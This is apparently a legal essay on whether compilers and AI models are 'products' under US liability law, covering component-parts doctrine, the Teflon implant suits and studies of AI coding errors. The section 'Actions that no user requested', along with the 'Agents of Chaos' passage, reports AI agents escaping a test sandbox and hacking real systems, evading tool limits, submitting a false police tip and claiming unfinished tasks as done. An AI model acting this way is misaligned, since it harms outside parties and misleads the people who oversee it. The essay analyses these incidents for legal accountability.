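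SCOCAblog favours the broader view of what counts as a product. It argues that a platform's software is the same product for everyone even though each person sees different posts, just as a hammer is the same product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture. This is a good answer to the judge in *K.G.M.*, whose emphasis on whether a product can be touched is hard to reconcile with the Restatement's treatment of electricity. The argument works less well for chatbots. The model is the same for everyone, but if it tells one user the wrong dose and another the right one, the case is about the difference between those answers.

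The verdict in *K.G.M.* also shows that plaintiffs can win without the label. More trials may follow. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that the parties were already arguing over evidence for the next round in September 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October, with many claims similar to those Meta had settled in August.

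### Compilers and bare model weights

None of these decisions involved a compiler or a model released only as weights, and both lack most of the features the judges examined. The table applies the judges' reasoning to both tools.

| Test | Compiler | Bare weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it tangible? | No, unless it comes as part of a device | No, unless they come as part of a device |
| Does a business distribute it like ordinary goods? | Yes, if it sells identical copies; doubtful if it is free or custom-made | Arguably, if it releases them commercially; doubtful if they are free |
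| Is it a technical tool or a source of ideas? | A technical tool | Both: a computer runs the weights, but people read the answers |
| Does the claim concern design or content? | Design, because translating code is its function | Often content, because the weights have no age checks or screens to redesign |

A commercial compiler does well on every test for a product except tangibility. If it mistranslates correct code, as in case A, it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" in the sense the court in *Winter* meant. The patient is not complaining about any idea the compiler expressed. Gonzalez Rogers described photo filters as "neutral, non-expressive tools", a description that fits a compiler even better.

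The free compiler GCC is a harder case, because the court in *Rodgers* treated the lack of commercial distribution as a reason to deny that something is a product. GCC's developers could also argue that the source code they publish is protected expression, as a federal appeals court recognised in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). But that protection mainly covers sharing and discussing code, and a patient hurt by a running program is complaining about what the program did. Section 230 would help a compiler maker little, since the mistranslation is the compiler's own error.

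Bare model weights are harder to classify. People do not read them for ideas the way they read a mushroom guide, so the weights themselves look like a technical component. But they do nothing until someone runs them, and the harm then usually comes through the model's answer. A company that downloads the weights also adds the screens, the memory and the age checks, the features most likely to count as design under *Garcia*.

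The patient's best argument would be that training is design. If a developer trained a model in a way that rewarded agreement with users, the resulting tendency to flatter them is built into every copy, just as an unstable base is built into every loader of the same design. The California plaintiffs make a similar argument about ChatGPT. It is more persuasive for a general tendency than for one wrong sentence. If the patient could show that a model regularly confused milligrams with micrograms, that would look like a defect, while a single odd answer looks more like an error in a book.

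A hosted chatbot may be easier to call a product than a downloaded model, because the chatbot's developer controls the features that judges have been willing to examine. This is awkward, since a downloaded model changes hands much as goods do, while a hosted chatbot resembles a continuing service.

### The ruling that would settle it

Each state decides what its own product law covers, so no single court can settle the question for the whole country. Ohio's law covers only tangible things, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the Ohio product claims. Both sides agreed that Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia do not recognise strict product liability. The US Supreme Court could decide how far Section 230 and the First Amendment protect chatbots, but not whether chatbots are products under Florida or California law.

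The California Supreme Court is the court most likely to give an influential answer, because it adopted strict liability in *Greenman* and other states have often followed it. An appeal from the coordinated ChatGPT cases would go first to the state's First Appellate District, whose published decisions bind trial judges unless another appellate district disagrees. A federal case could also bring the question to the California Supreme Court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, which includes a strict liability claim, while related state proceedings went on, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). If that case reached the Ninth Circuit, its judges could ask the California Supreme Court to decide the state-law question.

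A ruling would be most useful after the parties had produced evidence about how the model was trained and tested. The court would have to decide whether a harmful answer can itself be evidence of a defective product, or whether only the features around the answer count. If answers count, and the First Amendment allows strict liability for them, the patient in case D has a product claim. If answers do not count, the patient must either show a defect in the surrounding features, such as a missing dose check, or prove negligence.

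Such a ruling might not change the legal status of compilers. To change it, an appellate court would need to adopt the remark in *Winter* as a holding, in a case where the software failed at its technical task and someone was physically hurt.

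## Whether an AI model is like a compiler

A compiler and an AI coding model both take text from a person and return something a computer can run. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that the hottest new programming language was English, which would make the model a kind of compiler for English. Compiler makers have almost never had to pay for harm, so AI developers would gain from the comparison. But licences and problems of proof explain much of why compiler makers have not paid, and neither depends on what a compiler does. The comparison helps a developer only where its model shares the features that make a compiler maker hard to blame.

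### A standard for judging the output

An international standard defines what a valid C program must do. If a 32-bit unsigned number holds its largest value, 4,294,967,295, and the program adds 1, the result must be 0. A compiler that produces anything else is wrong, even if the programmer wanted a different result. In case A, where the compiler mistranslated the pump's code, an expert witness could compare the machine instructions with the standard and show the jury the error.

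The standard also has deliberate gaps. It places no requirements on how a compiler handles a program that uses a null pointer, an address that refers to nothing. In 2009 the security researcher Brad Spengler published an attack on Linux that relied on this gap. Linux programmers had used a pointer before checking whether it was null. GCC deleted the check because it could never have made a difference in a valid program, and the deletion helped attackers take over the machine. Because GCC had followed the standard, its makers would have a strong answer to a claim that the compiler departed from its intended design, but a court could still ask whether a reasonable design would have kept the check or printed a warning.

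No comparable document exists for an AI model. Developers do publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but these set aims like honesty and cannot list the right answer to every question. Many answers are still plainly wrong by an outside standard. The prescribing information for apixaban shows that a doubled dose is an error, and a pump's requirements state its maximum dose. The missing specification therefore matters most to a manufacturing-defect claim, and much less to a negligence or design claim, where the patient can use the outside standard.

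### How often each goes wrong

Yang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah showed in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) that compilers fail more often than most programmers assume. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, avoiding code whose behavior the C standard leaves open, so that each program had only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the final values of the variables. If one compiler's version gave a different result from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning.

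The CompCert compiler did best. Its developers have proved mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that most of its translation preserves a program's meaning. Csmith found errors in the parts that the proof did not cover. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslation, even after about six years of processor time. A patient in case A could cite CompCert as a reasonable alternative design. The compiler maker would reply that CompCert produces slower programs than the best ordinary compilers and supports fewer machines.

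Later researchers kept finding compiler bugs. In *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014), Le, Afshari and Su ran real programs, noted which lines had not run and deleted some of them. The shortened program should have given the same result on the same input, so any difference exposed a compiler error. In eleven months they found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, another widely used compiler. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr reported more than 220 bugs in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (2020).

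But these bugs rarely make ordinary programs fail. In *Compiler Fuzzing: How Much Does It Matter?* (2019), Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues tested past LLVM mistranslation bugs, most of them found by tools like Csmith, on more than 10 million lines of real code from 309 software packages. Almost half of the tool-found bugs changed the compiled version of at least one package, but they caused only two failures when the team ran the packages' own tests. Those tests could have missed some errors, but the result helps explain why so few people can point to an injury caused by a compiler.

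AI models make mistakes in ordinary work. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to write 392 small server programs and then attacked the ones that worked. The best model, OpenAI's o1, produced working code 62 per cent of the time, and on average the researchers could break into about half of each model's working programs. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents 200 tasks from real projects. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet solved 61 per cent of them, but only 10.5 per cent of its solutions were both working and secure. The researchers had picked tasks on which human programmers had introduced security flaws, so that figure would be too pessimistic for everyday work. Much stronger models have appeared since both studies.

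Courts should not compare these percentages directly with the compiler figures. Csmith's total counts separate bugs, many of which only strange programs trigger, while the AI studies measure how often an attempt fails. It is better to compare AI-written code with human-written code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) does this with more than 500,000 samples in Python and Java. The AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more high-risk security flaws.

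A high error rate makes a model's mistakes easier to foresee, though it does not by itself make the model defective, any more than human error makes every programmer negligent. A compiler maker can say that it had no reason to expect a particular mistranslation in a pump's software, which is harder to argue for a unit error when the developer's own tests showed that such errors were frequent.

### Whether engineers can qualify the tool

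Industries where a hidden error can kill people have rules about when engineers may rely on a tool. Aviation's rules are in DO-330, a 2011 standard that accompanies DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. A tool needs qualification only if a team uses it to replace or shorten a required step and does not verify its output another way. There are five levels of qualification, and the level required depends on the damage an error could do.

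The strictest level, TQL-1, applies to a tool that could put an error into software whose failure would be catastrophic. The evidence required resembles that for flight software itself, including written requirements, design records and tests of each requirement. A tool that can only miss an error usually falls under TQL-5, for which the user mainly has to show that the tool does what the project needs.

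Aircraft companies usually do not qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled program thoroughly and expect those tests to reveal mistranslations. Some tools that generate code from engineering diagrams have been qualified at the strictest level. Teams that use one of these tools, KCG from the SCADE toolset, can skip much of the review of the C code it generates.

ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, requires engineers to judge whether a fault in the tool could introduce or hide an error in safety-related software, and how likely the team would be to catch that error. If the team would very probably catch it, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise the engineers may have to test the tool, assess how its maker developed it, or show that it has worked well in similar use. The requirements are stricter for more dangerous systems.

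An aircraft project could use an AI coding tool without qualifying it, as with an ordinary compiler, if the team reviewed and tested everything the tool wrote. Qualifying the tool at TQL-1 would be very difficult, because nobody can write complete requirements for what a general-purpose model should produce from every request. TQL-5 is more realistic, for example for a model that looks for a defined list of faults, though the team would have to keep the model's version and settings unchanged.

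Testing alone cannot make up for the missing requirements. If a model answers 3,000 randomly chosen dosing questions without a mistake, its developer can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A hospital group that asks 100,000 such questions a year could still get up to about 100 wrong doses. This estimate holds only if the test questions resemble the real ones and the developer does not change the model.

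Lawyers may also overstate how much it matters that models are less predictable than compilers. Given the same code and settings, a compiler normally produces the same output every time, while a chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days. This matters in case D, where the nurse uses the answer at once. But in case C, the programmer saves the AI-written code, so it no longer varies and the pump maker can test it like any other code.

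Both standards make the company that uses a tool responsible for qualifying it for the intended use. ISO 13485, a quality standard for medical devices, similarly requires a pump maker to validate the software it uses in production and quality control, in proportion to the risk. If the pump maker skipped that validation, the patient would have good evidence of negligence against it, but this would not excuse a toolmaker that hid a known fault.

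### Who supplies the content

A compiler adds some material of its own, such as start-up routines, and rearranges instructions to make the program faster, but none of this should change what a valid program does. When a compiler adds anything more, something has gone wrong. In 2015, for example, someone circulated a doctored copy of Xcode, Apple's programming toolset, that planted malicious code in the apps people built with it.

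An AI model is meant, in large part, to add substance. A programmer might ask for a routine that sets a pump's dose without mentioning units or a maximum. The code the model writes has to use some units, and it will either include a maximum or omit one. No person chose these details, although the programmer can read and change them. The compiler maker in case B can point out that the mistake was already in the programmer's text. The AI developer in case C can say this only if the mistake was in the request.

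The gap is wider when a model can act as well as write. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, file storage and the power to run commands on their own virtual machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. After a dispute about keeping a secret, one agent disabled its email client because it had no tool for deleting the message. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not.

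The researchers were looking for failures, so their eleven case studies do not show how common such behaviour is. Most high-level direction still came from people, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions. According to Shapira and colleagues, the company that supplies the model shapes an agent's conduct through training, and the agent's owner shapes it through instructions and permissions. A court could use that division to distinguish a fault in the model from an owner's careless grant of access.

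This is the most directly relevant of the five differences to liability. An AI developer cannot use the compiler maker's best argument, that the tool only carried out what someone else wrote. The developer is still not liable for every unwanted detail, because the patient must show a defect or carelessness.

### Actions that no user requested

Two companies have described cases in which models they were using themselves did unwanted things to outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to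 federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, reported "minimal real-world impact" and said it had notified each agency.

In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled out a form on a Philadelphia police site and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

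Nobody at Anthropic asked for a false tip, so the model supplied the harmful content. But people decided to let a model make up tasks and carry them out on live websites, with the obvious risk that it would submit a form in error. A negligence claim would therefore focus on the test rather than the wording of the tip. It would also require damage that the law compensates, and wasted police time may not qualify.

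The OpenAI incident was much more serious. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment isolated from the internet. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got past the isolation and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. An internal research model did much of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI says the actions were unintended and resulted from the models' attempts to solve the test.

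California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, in *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

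The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money people and organisations lost, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, so the court order may matter more, though a judge could count violations in ways that produce a far larger sum.

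OpenAI responded that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had found. As of early December, the state's claims were still allegations. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October had already cited the incident, and that Iowa's suit includes a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

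OpenAI's own report gives some support to California's allegation that the company ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped the sandbox. It describes agents using Artifactory in May to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and compromising it in early July, which caused an outage. Those events do not prove that anyone understood the danger in time, but they make it harder to call the later break-in a complete surprise. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm and not its exact course, so a deployer should expect an agent's unpredictability as part of the risk. On that reasoning, OpenAI did not need to foresee the particular flaw in Artifactory.

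OpenAI could argue that the models mistook real systems for part of an exercise. Similar incidents in Anthropic's own security tests give some reason to doubt this. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions. Anthropic also found that its models never departed from the exercises they had been given, and sometimes tried to stop. These findings are only weak evidence about OpenAI's models because they concern another company's.

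The compiler comparison is little help to OpenAI here, because OpenAI developed, deployed and used the model itself and so has no customer to blame. Strict product liability is also a poor fit, since under *Greenman* it depends on placing a product on the market, and the research model was for internal use only. A court may decide the case without deciding whether a model is like a compiler or counts as a product.

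### Control after release

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT too flattering, and users did not have to install anything. GCC's developers can publish a corrected version of their compiler, but a pump maker may keep using the old one for years, partly because it would have to repeat its tests if it switched. A developer that publishes its model's weights is in much the same position as GCC's developers, since it cannot take back copies people have already downloaded.

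Under section 10 of the Restatement (Third), an American seller may have to warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale, if a reasonable seller would do so. Courts consider how serious the risk is, whether the seller can identify the people at risk, and whether it can reach them. A company with user accounts and a message box on every screen will find it hard to argue that it could not reach its users. Under section 11, a seller generally has no duty to recall a product unless the government orders it to, though a seller that begins a recall voluntarily must carry it out with reasonable care. Courts wrote that rule for goods that are expensive to collect and repair, and they might reconsider it for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw centrally.

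A maker's control over its product therefore differs more between hosted and open-weight AI models than between AI models and compilers. A compiler that runs as an online service is closer to a chatbot in this respect, because its maker can repair it centrally.

### Libraries, spreadsheets and other tools

Several tools fall between a compiler and a model. A library is ready-made code that programmers include in their own programs, and a static analyser checks code for faults without running it.

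| Tool | Standard for the output | Typical error | Usual check | Who supplies the content | Control after release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler | Language standard | Rare mistranslation | Tests of the compiled program | Programmer | Little, once downloaded |
| Library | Its documentation | A bug in every program that includes it | Tests, and reading the source if it is open | The library's authors, for the functions they wrote | They can publish a fix but not install it |
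| Spreadsheet program | Arithmetic and the manual | Usually the user's wrong formula | Recalculation by another method | User | Little for installed copies, full for online ones |
| Static analyser | The list of faults it looks for | Missed faults and false alarms | Trials on code with known faults | Programmer; the tool adds only warnings | Little, once installed |
| Search engine | None for the best ranking | A misleading result near the top | The reader opens the page | Mostly other websites | Full |
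| Hosted AI model | No full specification | A wrong answer or unwanted action | Varies with the task | User and developer | Full |
| Open-weight AI model | No full specification | A wrong answer or unwanted action | Varies with the task | User, developer and anyone who retrains it | Almost none |

An AI model that writes code is more like a library than a compiler, because both supply program logic that the customer did not write. But every customer gets the same library, so one company's discovery of a bug can protect the rest. When researchers disclosed a severe flaw in the logging library Log4j in December 2021, its maintainers could publish a fix and list the affected versions. An AI developer can issue a similar notice for a mistake that its model makes regularly, but not for one that the model made in a single customer's code.

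The source of an error can matter more than the type of tool. For example, Excel 2007 displayed 850 multiplied by 77.1 as 100,000 instead of 65,535. That was Microsoft's error, but when a user writes a formula that leaves out a row, the error is the user's. Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI model writes the formula, because the mistake may come from neither the user's request nor the spreadsheet program.

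Search engines match hosted models in control, but they mostly point to pages that other people wrote, so Section 230 protects them better.

### Evidence that would change the comparison

Better measurements of AI-written code could strengthen the comparison between models and compilers. The most useful study would give current models and experienced programmers the same safety-critical tasks, put all the code through the same review and count the dangerous faults that remained. If the models did as well as the programmers, a patient would find it harder to argue that the developer should have kept its model out of such work. If reviewers missed many more faults in the AI-written code, the pump maker's approval would be a weaker reason to excuse the developer.

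Proof could make more of a difference than statistics. A model can write a program along with a mathematical proof that the program meets a stated requirement, and a small, trusted program can then check the proof. The pump maker would not have to trust the model, whose errors would mainly add time and expense. But the proof covers only what the requirement states. If the requirement omits a maximum dose, a program with a correct proof could still make the pump deliver ten times too much.

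The most important evidence in an individual case is the record of what the user asked for. If the programmer in case C specified the wrong maximum and the model copied it, the developer is in nearly the same position as the compiler maker in case B. If the request was sound and the model introduced the tenfold error, the comparison fails on the most important point. The pump maker and the developer should keep these records, because without them the patient could not tell which of the two happened.

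## Whether suppliers of components should answer for the finished product

Even when an AI model introduced the error that hurt someone, its developer can argue that the model was only one part of another company's product. In *MacPherson*, Cardozo left open whether the makers of parts owe a duty to the final user. American courts have since developed the component-parts rule, under which the supplier of a sound component is not liable for the finished product unless it played a substantial part in integrating the component into that product.

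### Two routes to liability

Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) lets an injured person hold a supplier liable by showing that the component was itself defective and that the defect caused the harm. European law has a similar rule for commercial suppliers. Section 5 also makes a supplier liable for a sound component if the injured person shows that the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the product's design, that the integration made the product defective, and that this defect caused the harm.

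McArthur Davis lost three fingers and half a thumb in 1996 at a Memphis factory that made microwave ovens. He had reached into the last press on a production line to clear scrap metal when a colleague restarted the line. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything crossed it. But another supplier had drawn up the line's layout to the factory owner's specifications, and that layout put a robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the factory had to switch the beam off. Davis sued Komatsu, which had made the presses. A federal judge ruled for the company, partly because the presses were not unreasonably dangerous when they left its factory.

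The appeals court asked Tennessee's highest court whether the state had a component-parts rule. Drowota (2001), in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al*, answered that it did, noting that every court to consider the rule had accepted it. He adopted section 5 of the Restatement and its commentary on substantial participation. A supplier participates substantially if it designs a component specifically for the product, helps to modify the product to fit the component, or plays a substantial role in choosing the component. Neither building a part to the buyer's specifications nor giving technical advice is enough by itself. A Komatsu technician had installed the presses, but that looks like technical service rather than helping to design the line.

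A component without adequate warnings counts as defective. California's jury instruction on the subject, *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, quotes a later opinion that explains *Webb*, the asbestos case, and lists warning defects alongside manufacturing and design defects. An AI developer could therefore lose the rule's protection if its tests showed that its model often confused drug units and it told nobody.

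### Why multi-use parts are usually exempt

The main reason for the exemption is that it would be expensive for suppliers to learn whether each finished product is safe. A company that sells valves may have customers who make log splitters, dialysis machines and fire engines. It would need an expert in every customer's trade, and the customers should already have such experts. Bowman (1996), in *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation*, added that making suppliers pay for a manufacturer's mistakes would be unfair and an intolerable burden on business, especially when the component is worth only a few cents.

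That case concerned a Teflon film with many safe uses, such as insulating pipes. A manufacturer used it in artificial jaw joints, where it broke up. The patients argued that the film was defective for a use its supplier could foresee. Bowman wrote for a federal appeals court that the defect lay in the implant's design and that foreseeability was irrelevant. He recognised exceptions for parts designed for a particular use and for suppliers with some control over the final design.

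This reasoning favours an AI developer whose customer uses a general model for an unsuitable purpose. It helps a developer much less if it trains a model to calculate doses and sells it to pump makers, because that model has a particular use and the developer presumably employs people who understand dosing.

### Google's part in Character.AI

Judge Conway applied section 5 to an AI supplier in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a teenager who had talked with chatbots for months. The company's two founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model. According to the complaint, they left after Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Megan Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component of the Character.AI app. Google replied that she had not alleged that the app contained any proprietary Google part, or that Google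 had substantially participated in integrating one.

On one reading of the complaint, Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that, in that case, Google would not have supplied a component. She cited a case about generic drug makers that had used the same label as other companies. Those companies had not supplied a component just because someone else chose to use an identical label. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes a research paper does not become a supplier to everyone who builds a model from it.

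Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and development, which Conway accepted as an allegation that Google had supplied a component. On substantial participation, Conway relied on a May 2023 partnership that gave the company access to Google's cloud infrastructure and specialised chips. Garcia alleged that the app "wouldn't be a product" without those chips. The alleged defect was the human-like manner of the model inside the app, which led her son to read too much into what the characters wrote.

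The reasoning on participation is weak. Character.AI also needed electricity, but that doesn't mean the power company helped design the app. Conway herself cited a case in which a seat maker had designed its seats together with the carmaker Saturn, and the judge in that case still found no substantial participation.

Conway gave a better reason in discussing a separate claim, that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Garcia alleged that Google offered these services only to highly sophisticated customers and tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. Conway contrasted this with a 2023 Supreme Court case in which Twitter had provided terrorists with the same service as everyone else. A supplier that adapts its service to one product has at least begun to help design that product. All of this rested on allegations that were never tested in court, because the case settled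 in January 2026.

Sayidali concludes in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* that AI suppliers who help to customise and integrate their models may be liable if the integration creates a defect. She suggests that they could make safety tests or content filters a condition of using their models in consumer products. This is sensible advice, but a developer that inspects a customer's design and demands changes looks more like a participant in that design than one that asks no questions. Courts could reduce this problem by treating general safety conditions like technical advice, which does not on its own count as participation.

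### Four ways of supplying a tool

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on component-supplier law to suggest factors for AI cases, including each company's expertise, the stage at which a precaution would be most efficient, and whether the supplier should have foreseen particular uses. A court that followed Bowman would have to drop the last factor, because he treated foreseeable use as irrelevant. How the tool reached the product would matter under either approach.

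Suppose a software company builds a dosing assistant on a hosted model, using the developer's standard interface, and the assistant gives the nurse in case D the wrong dose. If the model regularly misplaces decimal points, the same error would appear in any product built on it, and the patient could argue that the model itself is defective. If the company gave the model an outdated dosing table, the fault lies in the company's design. The Teflon case helps the developer most when the model is reliable at most tasks but poor at dosing, because a component that is unsuitable for a particular use is not necessarily defective. That argument is much weaker if the developer advertised the model to hospitals.

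Selling standard access is not substantial participation, though sending engineers to write the assistant's instructions probably is. A hosted model can also change after it is built into a product, whereas the Teflon film stayed the same once the manufacturer had built it into an implant. If the assistant passed its tests in March and began to fail in April, when the developer replaced its model, the patient could reasonably argue that the developer had altered the finished product.

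Fine-tuning is further training on a deployer's own examples, and it changes the component itself. An expert could put the nurse's question to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. If both gave the wrong dose, the fault was probably there from the start, but if only the fine-tuned model did, the deployer's examples are the likelier cause. However, Reed and colleagues point out that some risks come from the interaction of different companies' technologies and may not appear until someone uses the system. If a developer knew that harmless-looking fine-tuning could weaken its model's safeguards and did not disclose this, the patient could allege a failure to warn. The developer's role in the fine-tuning also matters, because running an automated service that accepts any customer's examples resembles technical support, while having staff choose the examples and tests amounts to designing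 a component for one product.

A developer that publishes its model's weights faces little risk under the participation route, since it may never learn who downloaded them. A company might remove the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests and put the result into a health app, which then recommends a fatal mixture of drugs. The developer would say it had released a model that refused such requests. It would probably also cite Conway's remarks about public technology, but these help it less than they seem to, because she was discussing technology similar to LaMDA, whereas the app would contain the developer's actual weights.

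The user's family could argue that the weights were defective from the start, because anyone could remove the safeguards for little money. In most states they would need to show a reasonable alternative design, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. That would be difficult for a health app, because a model trained without information about fatal drug mixtures could not warn users against them. The company that removed the safeguards is the more natural defendant.

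The compiler in case A stays on the pump maker's computers, but the start-up code it adds ships with the pump. Whether the compiler counts as a component may not matter much, because a compiler that mistranslates correct code is itself defective. In case B the compiler worked properly, so its maker would be liable only if it had taken a substantial part in designing the pump's software. Answering a support question about compiler settings would not be enough.

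### Teflon in jaw implants

The Teflon litigation shows that a supplier can face legal costs even when it wins under the component-parts rule. In 1967 DuPont, which made Teflon, learned that Charles Homsy planned to use it in implants he was developing at a Houston hospital. DuPont wrote that it did not make Teflon for medical use, and that in published studies pure Teflon implants had worn badly and tended to disintegrate in load-bearing joints. It supplied the hospital only after an agent signed a disclaimer. Homsy replied that he knew the studies, called DuPont's account of them "crucially incomplete", and said that later research had solved the problem. His company, Vitek, began selling the jaw implants with federal approval in 1983. By the late 1980s the Teflon film was breaking into particles inside patients' jaws.

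After Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients who had received its implants sued DuPont. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) counts 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont earned only a few thousand dollars from all the implants combined. DuPont won every suit that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or roughly $61,000 per suit.

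Heaney, one of the three judges on Bowman's panel, dissented in *Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implant Recipients v. E.I. Du Pont De Nemours*. He objected to protecting suppliers who knew both how a customer would use their product and that the use was gravely dangerous. He would have let a jury decide what DuPont knew and whether it should have refused to sell. His principle is good, but DuPont was a poor example of it because the company had raised the danger with a specialist who had already read the research. A supplier that knew something its customer did not would be a stronger example.

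Other suppliers noticed what the litigation had cost. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, amid a separate wave of suits over silicone breast implants. In one industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Suppliers earned so little from implants that leaving the market was easy. Many of those that stayed demanded indemnities and proof of insurance. The problem may have spread beyond plastics. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, which Galasso and Luo also wrote, repeats a Medtronic executive's statement that some established chip makers would not supply chips for implanted devices.

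### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

At a US House of Representatives hearing, one speaker complained that suppliers almost always won these cases, but only after spending thousands or millions of dollars. Congress responded in August 1998. The text in the House Judiciary Committee's *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998) protects companies that supply materials or parts for implants from liability unless they made the implant, resold the finished implant, or supplied materials that did not meet the contract or the agreed specifications. People who blamed silicone breast implants for their injuries kept their existing rights against suppliers.

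The procedure matters as much as the exemption, because a supplier can ask for dismissal at the start and the patient generally cannot demand the supplier's documents until the judge has ruled. In most cases the patient must also sue the implant's manufacturer. US Congress' *Public Law 105-230* (1998) states that the protections "do not protect negligent suppliers", and a court can bring a dismissed supplier back into the case after a judgment against the manufacturer if the supplier's negligence helped to cause the harm. According to Galasso and Luo, suppliers invoked the Act five times in its first 18 years and succeeded each time.

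### What happened to implant patents

Galasso, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Luo, of Harvard Business School, used the Teflon suits as a natural experiment. They sorted American medical-device patents from 1985 to 1995 into 2,696 narrow technical categories, such as artificial vocal cords. They classed a category as implants if at least 80 per cent of its patents concerned implants. They left out jaw and breast implants, where patients' fears or the manufacturers' own legal troubles might have explained a decline. They compared the implant categories with other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy.

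Before 1990, implant categories averaged 0.52 fewer patents a year than other device categories. From 1990 on, the other categories averaged 2.06, so implant categories would have averaged 1.54 if the gap had stayed the same. They actually averaged about 0.98, which is 36 per cent lower. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the shortfall grew over the following years as more suppliers left.

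Hospital data showed no significant drop in implant operations relative to other operations, which is evidence against the explanation that patients wanted fewer implants after the scandals. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which sold to the same market but could more easily buy materials outside the United States. Applications to market high-risk implants fell by about half relative to applications for other high-risk devices. DuPont and the other material makers did not reduce their own patenting in polymers, so the damage to innovation occurred among their customers.

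The evidence that implant patenting fell is convincing, but how much this harmed patients is less certain. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't fully count the injuries that unsafe new implants might have caused. Implant patenting recovered within four or five years of the 1998 Act. The Act may not be the only reason, because implant makers had also found other materials and offered their suppliers better indemnities.

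### Liability and safer design

Liability does not always discourage innovation. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that large American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs generally spent more on research, as long as those costs were not extreme. This is a correlation, and other features of those industries could explain part of it. Galasso and Luo found in 2017 that medical device patenting fell in states that limited doctors' liability for malpractice. Doctors who feared lawsuits less may have had less reason to buy devices that helped them avoid mistakes.

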